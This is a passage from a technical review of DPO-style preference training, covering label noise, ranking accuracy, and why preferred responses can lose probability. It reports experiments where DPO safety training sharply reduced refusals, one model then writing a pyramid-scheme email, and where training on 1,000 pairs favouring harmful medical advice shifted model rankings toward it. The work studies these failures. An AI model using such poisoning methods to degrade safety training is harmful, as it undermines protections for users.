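The extra term from smoothing makes the loss rise again at large margins. For a single label, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1, so β again limits the drift. Like IPO, smoothing sets the same target margin for every pair that the model can fit separately. It does not correct for the label noise, because it pulls the learned preference probabilities even closer to one half.

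The other correction, used in robust DPO, makes the average loss over random flips equal to the loss on clean labels:

((1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

With unlimited data, this correction recovers the clean preference probabilities, which smoothing does not. But its extra term has the opposite sign to smoothing's, so the loss on a single label falls without limit as the margin grows. A model that can fit each pair separately therefore drifts even faster than under plain DPO. The correction is suitable only when something else, such as limited model capacity or early stopping, prevents the model from memorizing labels.

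A third option is a loss that levels off for very negative margins, such as the Savage loss. When the model disagrees with a label by a margin of −5, the logistic loss gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.99, while the Savage loss gives it 0.013. This reduces the damage from wrong labels, but correct labels also have almost no effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a large margin.

Fisch and colleagues replace the labels instead of correcting the loss. They train a separate reward model on the preference data, then use a squared loss to fit the differences in DPO's implicit rewards to the reward model's differences. These targets are finite, and they can reflect what the reward model has learned from similar pairs. The method beat both DPO and IPO on summarization data selected so that shorter summaries won at least half the time, although the underlying reward tended to favour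 longer ones. On ordinary helpfulness data, its best version won 65.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.2 per cent for DPO. The small difference suggests that single labels did little harm there, perhaps because the researchers tuned β and used validation data to choose when to stop training.

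## Does a trained model give preferred responses higher probability?

The consistency results for DPO are about the order of implicit rewards, while likelihood ranking accuracy measures the order of raw probabilities. How often the two orders disagree depends mainly on how wrong the reference model's rankings were.

### How large an error DPO can correct

Let c = log(π_ref(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) be the reference model's error on a pair, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The reference model then gives the rejected response eᶜ times the probability of the preferred one.

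With exact preference probabilities, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by (η / (1 − η))^(1/β), so it makes the preferred response the more probable one only if (1/β) · log(η / (1 − η)) is greater than c. With η = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 4,800, which is enough only if c is below about 8.5 nats. c can easily be larger because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 100 tokens and the reference model gives the preferred one 0.2 nats less log probability per token on average, c is 20.

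A smaller β allows larger corrections but ties the trained model less closely to the reference model. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a condition of this kind for losses over rankings. For DPO it amounts to β ≤ log(η / (1 − η)) / c, where c is the size of the error to be corrected. With η = 0.7, correcting an error of 20 nats requires a β of about 0.04 or less.

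With one label per pair, the optimal margin is infinite, so DPO would eventually correct any error. Chen and colleagues show that the loss on the pair must first fall to −log σ(βc). This is because the margin m equals β times the sum of c and the trained model's log-odds, so the raw order is right exactly when m is at least βc.

The table gives this threshold for β = 0.1. The last column is based on a simple model of training in which the margin grows in proportion to the pair's gradient weight.

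| Reference model's error | Loss at which the order flips | Gradient weight at that point | Training time needed, relative to 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.474 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 133 |

When a pair's loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.5, training has closed only 4.3 nats of the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the gap was large at the start, the gradient has almost vanished by the time the order flips, because the loss is already close to zero.

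### The first measurements

Chen and colleagues were the first to systematically measure likelihood ranking accuracy, using open models of the time with up to about 7 billion parameters. Preference-tuned models scored below 60 per cent on most common data sets. The most detailed results are for the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people judged each pair, so the votes give a rough estimate of η. The researchers report accuracy for both raw probabilities and average log probability per token. They also use the formula for DPO's optimum to estimate the accuracy a perfectly trained model would reach.

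| Model | Per-token accuracy | Ideal (median) | Raw accuracy | Ideal (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The ideal figures are less reliable than the measured ones. Chen and colleagues did not know which β each developer had used, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the median. They also counted a unanimous vote of four people as odds of about 1,000 to 1. At β = 10, even these odds only double the reference model's odds, so the ideal raw accuracy should stay close to that of the untuned model, which was 41.5 per cent for Zephyr. But the lowest ideal value they report for Zephyr is 90 per cent. For that to be right, the untuned model must have given the two responses probabilities within a factor of two of each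 other in most of the pairs it misordered, which is implausible for whole responses. The per-token ideal figures are also unreliable because the formula holds for the probabilities of whole responses, not for averages per token.

Tuned models can be compared with untuned ones without reference to an ideal accuracy. DPO raised Zephyr's raw accuracy from 41.5 to 42.1 per cent and Tulu's from 41.9 to 42.1 per cent. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model without preference training, scored 40.2 per cent. However, these models had not been trained on the AlpacaFarm pairs, so the small gains could reflect poor generalization rather than a failure to learn.

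Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the models had begun to overfit.

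The flip condition explains this well. Most of the pairs that were in the right order when training stopped were ones the reference model had already ordered correctly. Pairs with large reference errors tended to be much longer, as we would expect if errors add up over tokens. The pairs with small errors also had clearer preferences. The result is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the training experiments used only DPO.

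### Length and the number of good answers

Raw probability is a poor way to compare responses of different lengths, because every extra token lowers a response's probability and judges often prefer the longer response. On the Stanford Human Preferences test set, which consists of Reddit comments, every model Chen and colleagues tested had a raw accuracy between 23 and 25 per cent, whether or not it had preference training. These scores are so similar, and so far below chance, that they probably reflect comment length more than anything the models had learned. Averaging per token raised accuracy on this set to between 41 and 45 per cent.

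A good model also need not give every preferred response a higher probability than every rejected one. Suppose a question has a million equally good answers that differ only in wording, and one bad answer, "I don't know". A model that writes a good answer 99 per cent of the time, with all wordings equally likely, gives each good answer a probability of about one in a million. The bad answer has a probability of 1 per cent, about 10,000 times that of any one good answer. Likelihood ranking accuracy is therefore zero on pairs that compare a good answer with the bad one, although the model nearly always answers well.

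For these reasons, a raw accuracy of 42 per cent does not show that a model writes bad answers, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend the measure as a test of quality. The objection applies much less to changes during training, because the lengths of the two responses in a pair stay the same. If DPO had moved the odds on many pairs by tens of nats in the right direction, raw accuracy should have risen noticeably. Raw accuracy is therefore a better measure of how far training has moved a model than of how good the model is.

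### Accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate of Pythia 2.8B against its reference model during DPO training, with GPT-4 judging answers to 500 training prompts. While the weights were close to their starting point, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

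In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied c in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A factor below one makes misordered pairs easier to flip, and a factor of zero removes the reference model from the loss. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the factor was 1.25 or more, where the reference model has a strong influence. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages abilities acquired in pretraining. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and both used a single small model.

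### Later measurements

More recent experiments also found small improvements from DPO, and larger ones from other losses. Haldar and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from models of different strengths, ranked them with a reward model, and kept only prompts with clear differences in score. They then measured how well per-token likelihood reproduced the ranking on 369 test prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, a listwise version of DPO based on Plackett-Luce raised pairwise accuracy from 67.9 to 68.5 per cent, while the best of the losses they proposed reached 70.0 per cent.

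For Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 52.2 per cent with the listwise DPO loss and to 56.6 per cent with the best new loss. The starting accuracy may be low partly because the base model gave unusually high probability to the worst responses, which usually came from an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The model trained with the most accurate loss won 70 per cent of comparisons with the base model, while one trained with another new loss won 81 per cent despite a lower accuracy of 55.4 per cent.

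*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports much higher accuracies for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after training on UltraFeedback. DPO models ordered 76 to 87 per cent of pairs correctly when the prompts were new but the responding models were familiar, and 60 to 73 per cent when both were new. These tests compared only the best and worst responses to each prompt, which are easier to order. *AMaPO* does not give the accuracy on the same pairs before training, so we cannot tell how much DPO contributed.

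SimPO scored higher than DPO in nearly all of these tests, but the comparison may mix two measures. Deng and colleagues define accuracy by raw probability, then treat the sign of each method's own score difference as equivalent. The two are not equivalent for SimPO, which scores responses by a per-token average, because a difference in length can reverse which response ranks higher.

They also tested the models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the content of a response from its style. DPO models ranked 90 to 92 per cent of pairs correctly when the better response also had the better style, but only 13 to 19 per cent when the worse response had the better style. Their average accuracy over all difficulty levels was 53 to 56 per cent, which is close to chance and obscures their strong tendency to rank by style.

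DPO can reverse a model's ranking of many pairs when the training data consistently favour one kind of response. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical advice. The share of medical test pairs in which the harmful response had the higher per-token likelihood rose from 16 per cent to 69 per cent with DPO and to 57 per cent with supervised training. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs ranked the harmful response higher 99 per cent of the time. The effect also depends on the model. In the same experiment with Qwen3 8B, no language model ranked the harmful response higher on more than 49 per cent of pairs in any domain.

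### How well implicit rewards rank new pairs

Implicit rewards often rank new pairs less accurately than a separate reward model does, even though, unlike raw probabilities, they remove the reference model's error from the comparison. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two kinds of reward. After Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B were trained on HH-RLHF, both kinds had similar accuracy on familiar data, but implicit rewards were 4 to 5 per cent less accurate on other data sets. After training on one set of chat data, however, Gemma 2B's implicit rewards were about 1 per cent more accurate on two others.

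Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to the way implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. Suppose, for example, that every response is a single token and that training changes only the network's last layer, which holds one list of weights for each token. The log-odds between two tokens then depend only on their two lists, and a DPO step on a pair changes only those lists. For two tokens that never appear in training, the implicit rewards stay equal throughout training, so accuracy remains at 50 per cent. A separate reward model can still rank the new tokens correctly if their internal representations resemble those of responses seen in training.

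With longer responses, a trained model's ranking can be worse than chance. Raising the probability of one token takes probability from others that fit the same context, including synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

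The six-model tests described earlier gave a more mixed result. These are the average accuracies, including those after training on RewardMATH, a mathematics data set:

| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from the same data | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
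| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same data | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The fifth row is the clearest evidence for the explanation, because the subject is the same as in training and the main difference is the form of the answers. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards do better in the third row. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap, so the weakness does not come from the reference model's errors.

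Even a perfect ranking by implicit reward would be weak evidence of what a model writes. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can give every correct response an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while its total probability of answering correctly rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could still need about 45 million attempts to produce a correct answer.

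## Why can training lower the probability of the preferred response?

Preferred responses can become less probable during training even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It occurs on a single pair when the preferred response becomes less probable, and on a data set when the average log probability of the preferred responses falls.

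In 2024, six groups reported that the probability of the preferred response can fall during training, in papers led by Pal, Lifan Yuan, Rafailov, Tajwar, Pang and Liu. Pal's group proposed DPOP in response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found the fall on test data, so it isn't confined to the training pairs.

The degenerate minimizers described earlier show that the DPO loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. They don't explain why gradient descent would make it less likely, since the gradient at every step gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one.

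### One token with independent logits

An earlier example showed that the preferred response gains probability if each response has its own adjustable score. The same holds for one-token responses if every token has its own logit. The gradient of log p(y⁺) is 1 − p(y⁺) for the preferred token's logit and −p(z) for the logit of any other token z. The −p terms come from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. The gradient of log p(y⁻) contains the same −p terms because the model predicts both tokens from the same context. DPO subtracts the second gradient from the first, so these terms cancel, leaving +1 for the preferred logit and −1 for the rejected one.

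If each response has its own logit, a small training step raises the logit of the preferred response y⁺ by ε and lowers that of the rejected response y⁻ by ε. This raises log p(y⁺) by about ε · (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻)), which is never negative. For example, suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.8 and "Never" and "Yes" 0.1 each, and we train it to prefer "No" to "Never". A step of 0.1 raises the probability of "No" to 0.823 and lowers "Never" to 0.084 and "Yes" to 0.093.

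Razin and colleagues prove that when each response is a single token, the preferred token's probability cannot fall if training on one prompt changes only the network's last layer. A fall therefore requires either training parameters that affect several tokens at once or responses longer than one token.

### Tokens that share a hidden state

A language model computes a hidden state from the prompt and the text so far. Each token has its own weights in the last layer, called its token vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of this vector and the hidden state. Changing the hidden state therefore changes every logit at once.

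Suppose the three tokens have the vectors No (1, 0), Never (1, 1) and Yes (−1, −3). With a hidden state of (4.16, −2.08), their probabilities are again 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never, which is (0, −1). A step of 0.1 leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 0.1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.3.

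| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Yes | 0.100 | 0.132 |

Training raises the log-odds of "No" over "Never" by 0.1, as intended, but it also makes "No" less probable and "Yes" more probable. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, so their difference lies entirely along the second, and "Yes" lies far in that direction.

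Whether the preferred response becomes less likely depends on the pair. If we train the same model to prefer "No" to "Yes", a step of 0.1 times the difference between their vectors raises the probability of "No" to 0.831 and lowers that of "Yes" to 0.028.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses. A large inner product between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens pushes the preferred token's probability down, as do other probable tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. The tokens whose vectors point furthest in that direction gain the most probability. Because token vectors often encode meaning, the token that gains most can be a word with the opposite meaning to the preferred one.

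The theorem also contains terms that raise the preferred token's probability, and it doesn't determine whether they outweigh the terms that lower it. One of the terms that raise it comes from training the token vectors, and it grows with the squared length of the hidden state. In the example, the probability of "No" falls because we held the token vectors fixed. If we had trained them at the same rate as the hidden state, this term would easily outweigh the fall, and the probability would rise. In a real network, training changes the hidden state through many layers of weights, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

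### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues ran such experiments with statements from the Persona data set, where a model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. After one pass of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts, at the point where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

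| Model | Trained to prefer | Before | At its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
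| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm. In Llama, the probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it went to tokens such as lower-case "yes", so a reader would hardly notice. In OLMo, some of the probability that "No" lost went to "Yes", which reverses the answer. Razin and colleagues call the first kind of displacement benign and the second catastrophic. They found similar results with IPO and with base models that had no prior supervised training.

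Training doesn't always lower the probability of a one-token preferred response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, and the preferred label became more probable when it was just "Positive" or "Negative". The two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of training examples. One likely factor in their different results is that a token whose probability starts at 0.99 has almost no room to rise.

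### Tokens after the first difference

Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on longer versions of the same labels. The probability of the preferred response fell when the label was "Positive sentiment", and fell further with "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The added words are the same in both responses, so they don't distinguish the preferred response from the other one.

When the preferred and rejected responses differ in only one token, the gradients from the tokens before it cancel exactly, because both responses have the same tokens in the same contexts. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO therefore cannot repair a weakness in a shared opening. At the differing token, the contexts are still identical, so the softmax terms cancel and the preferred token's probability tends to rise, as in the independent case. After that token, the responses have the same tokens but in different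 contexts, so the softmax terms come from two different distributions and no longer cancel.

Suppose the preferred response starts with "Positive", the rejected response starts with "Negative", and the next word in both is "sentiment", with a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.7 after "Negative". Training pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the preferred response and down by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the rejected one. If the two contexts are so similar that each push acts fully on both, the net push is −0.2, and "sentiment" becomes less probable even after "Positive". If there is only one alternative word, and its logit gets the opposite push, the log probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" falls by 0.04 per unit of step size. If the first word has a probability of 0.9 of being "Positive" and 0.1 of being "Negative", the log probability of "Positive" rises by 0.2 per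 unit. Six shared words like "sentiment" would lower the log probability of the preferred response by 0.24 per unit, which outweighs that rise and makes the whole response less probable.

The calculation assumes that the model is more confident in the shared words after the preferred token. Yuan and colleagues, following Pal's group, make the same assumption in their theorem. They found that in GPT-2 the gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some identical words were almost parallel.

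### The CHES score

The same reasoning extends to responses that differ throughout. An update in one context changes the token vectors, which shifts the logits in another context in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden states. Lowering the probability of a rejected response therefore also lowers the probability of a preferred response, most strongly when their hidden states are similar.

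Razin and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The first term measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred response's, and the second measures how much the preferred response's tokens raise one another's probability. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred response's probability.

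The derivation simplifies by treating the hidden state after each possible piece of text as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes all hidden states from the same weights. The exact formula also multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions, but CHES sets every coefficient to one because most were positive in the models and data examined. For one-token responses, the score is always zero because both sums contain the same hidden state. It therefore cannot distinguish "No over Never" from "No over Yes", a difference that depends on the token vectors.

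To test CHES, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their scores and took five groups of 512, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The preferred responses' log probabilities rose in the groups with low scores and fell in those with higher scores, with larger falls as the scores increased. This pattern held for OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and the results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

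They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which Pal's group had suggested as a cause. The other was the inner product of the two final hidden states. Neither predicted displacement, and the preferred responses became more probable in almost all of the groups formed with these measures.

Part of the success of CHES may be due to response length. Nearly all inner products between hidden states are positive in current models. If they all had the same value c, a pair with a 50-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one would score 2,500c, and a pair with the lengths reversed would score −5,000c. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. They did not include the difference in length as a competing measure, so the test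 doesn't show how much the hidden states add beyond length.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) starts from the effect of the downward push on the rejected response alone. This push lowers the rejected token's logit by 1 − p(y⁻) and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. The logit of the most likely token therefore rises most, and that token can take probability from all the others.

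Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.70, the preferred one 0.20, a third 0.09 and the rejected one 0.01. Pushing down the rejected token with a step of 1 changes these to 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. The preferred token loses 0.06, even though the rejected token started at only 0.01. If the rejected token had started at 0.5, with the others in the same proportions, the same step would have raised the preferred token from 0.101 to 0.116. This is why Ren and Sutherland expect the problem to be worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, as it often is when other models or people wrote the data.

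In experiments on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, every kind of response tracked became less probable during DPO, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected responses. Probability moved to the model's most likely next token at each point in the preferred response. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, which shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. The tokens do not form a response the model would write, because each is predicted from the original text rather than from the model's earlier predictions.

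In a second test, they first gave the model supervised training on both responses, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely when DPO began. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and those of the most likely tokens rose less, as the theory predicts.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the full explanation. In the one-token model that Ren and Sutherland analyse, the upward push on the preferred token cancels the softmax terms that cause the squeezing. With both pushes, the same step raises the preferred token's probability in the example from 0.20 to 0.41. The objection is sound for one token in a fixed context, but in longer responses, the preferred and rejected tokens have different contexts after the first point where the responses differ, so the upward push no longer cancels the squeezing exactly. Ren and Sutherland note that the effect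 becomes more complicated when both pushes act on whole texts.

Later work often keeps the simpler setting. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models training on the rejected response as using a negative learning rate, and traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply. The same objection applies, because this analysis treats the downward push on the rejected response separately. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to rejected responses that the model already assigns low probability. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still enough to cause damage.

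### Comparing the explanations

The explanations make different predictions, which the experiments can partly separate.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Similar responses | Pairs with similar hidden states cause the largest falls |
| Unlikely rejected responses | The fall shrinks when the rejected response is more probable |
| Limited capacity or many examples | A large model trained on one prompt shows no fall |
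| Supervised training beforehand | No fall without it, and a larger fall after more of it |

The preferred response can lose probability even when capacity is not the limit, since the probability of a single preferred token fell when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on one prompt. Training on more examples can make the fall worse. One cause is a response that is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another, and Razin and colleagues prove that pairs with entirely different tokens can also contribute.

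Some decreases in probability are also appropriate given the data. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies, and otherwise lowers it. A response that wins one comparison but would lose most others should become less probable.

Supervised training isn't necessary for displacement, which also occurred in base models without it. But Ren and Sutherland confirmed an earlier finding that longer supervised training makes the preferred response's probability fall further. This makes sense if that training used the preferred responses. Once it has raised their average log probability as high as the model can, any further change must lower it.

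*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a stronger argument, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of the preferred response. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference model is minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it cannot be positive. But this average includes the rejected responses. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training raises the preferred one to 0.9, its log probability rises by 0.59 while the other's falls by 1.61. The average change is -0.51, even though the preferred response became more likely. The argument works only when the preferred responses by themselves are distributed like the reference model's output.

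The effects of similar responses and of unlikely rejected responses are harder to separate. Evidence from reinforcement learning helps because the model learns from its own answers, which are less likely to be improbable under that model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each mathematics question from models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They made one update per question, always from the same starting weights, and measured the change in the correct answers' log probability.

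For many questions, the probability of the correct answers barely rose, and for one model a significant share of correct answers became less probable. Removing the downward push on wrong answers made the gains much larger, several times as large for many questions. The gains were smallest where the wrong answers were nearly correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. This favours similarity as the explanation, since the fall occurs even without responses from another source. The downward push is still useful, however, because removing it lowered the average performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3 per cent and made the correct answers gain less on some questions.

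The two causes can act together. A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) includes both for models that use search tools. An incorrect response lowers the probability of a correct one more if the model gives the incorrect response a low probability and if the two responses have similar hidden states. In the "sentiment" example too, a lower probability makes the downward push stronger, and similar contexts let more of it reach the preferred response.

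### The disentanglement condition

Whether the preferred response falls also depends on how strongly the loss pushes on each response. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and let d⁺ and d⁻ be the strengths with which the loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. A small step then changes the log probabilities in proportion to

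preferred: d⁺ · ‖g⁺‖² − d⁻ · (g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: d⁺ · (g⁺ · g⁻) − d⁻ · ‖g⁻‖².

If the gradients are unrelated, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls. Usually they point in similar directions, and each push then partly undoes the other. Write ρ for the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they are parallel. For positive ρ, the preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise exactly when

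ρ · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ ≤ d⁺ / d⁻ ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call this range the disentanglement band. Yuan and colleagues had already derived equivalent inequalities for margin-based losses, and the newer paper extends them to losses with a separate term for each response. As the gradients become parallel, the band shrinks to a single point.

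In the shared-parameter example, g⁺ is (0.2, 0.2) and g⁻ is (0.2, 1.2), so ρ is 0.81 and the band runs from 3.5 to about 5.3. DPO and IPO always weight the two responses' gradients equally, so their ratio is 1. The table shows how fast each log probability changes at different ratios, with d⁻ fixed at 1.

| d⁺ / d⁻ | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.20 | +2.80 |
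| 3.5 (lower edge) | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4.3 (inside the band) | +0.06 | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| 6 (above the band) | +0.20 | +0.20 | −1.80 |

At the lower edge, "No" keeps its probability, but all the probability that "Never" loses goes to "Yes". The condition prevents the preferred response from losing probability, but it doesn't control which other responses gain it.

For SimPO, the ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by that of the preferred one. SimPO therefore gives relatively more weight to the preferred response when the rejected one is longer, which is also when CHES tends to be high. The supervised term in SLiC-HF also raises the ratio. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on summaries, DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses and SLiC-HF raised it, consistent with the inequalities.

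Chen, Wu and colleagues measured the band during training on models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. On Pythia 2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered the probabilities of both responses. CPO, which adds a supervised term to a DPO-like loss, often went above the band and raised both. DIL-BCE, which has separate terms for the two responses, stayed inside the band. DDRO also has separate terms, but it left the band on the same Pythia model and failed to preserve the probability of the preferred response, so separate terms don't guarantee that a loss stays inside.

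The agreement is somewhat expected, because the condition is a first-order calculation of the changes it predicts. The calculation describes plain gradient steps on one pair, while the experiments used batches of 32 and AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update. The condition is useful in practice because the gradients can show that a fall is coming before the probabilities drop. It does not explain why the two gradients align, which is what the work on token vectors and hidden states tries to explain.

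## When does a falling preferred probability do harm, and what prevents it?

Any particular long response is so improbable that a fall in its probability hardly affects what users see. If the log probability of one refusal falls from −20 to −80, the model goes from writing that exact text about twice in a billion attempts to practically never, but it could still refuse every time using different words. Whether the displacement is benign or catastrophic depends on where the lost probability goes. The loss looks the same in both cases, so developers have to check what the model writes.

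### Safety training that reduced refusals

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, who tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both had the same label, PairRM chose the preferred one. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85 per cent of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

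On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates fell similarly on the test prompts. In one example, Llama had written two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email.

For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never" in the one-token experiments, where training against one also made the other less likely. Breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM gave similar results, so PairRM's rankings did not cause the drop in refusal rates. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full data.

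The researchers then compared three remedies. One added a supervised term for the preferred response to the loss. Another kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similar two responses' hidden states are. The third used "gold" responses from a range of other models, labelled by people.

| Training | Preferred log probability, Gemma | Preferred log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
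|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the most distinct 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

In the third row, filtering raised refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. Most of the pairs kept after filtering contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. The supervised term stopped the fall in preferred probability.

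Filtering worked only when it kept no more than 15 per cent of the pairs. Results were similar up to that point, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept.

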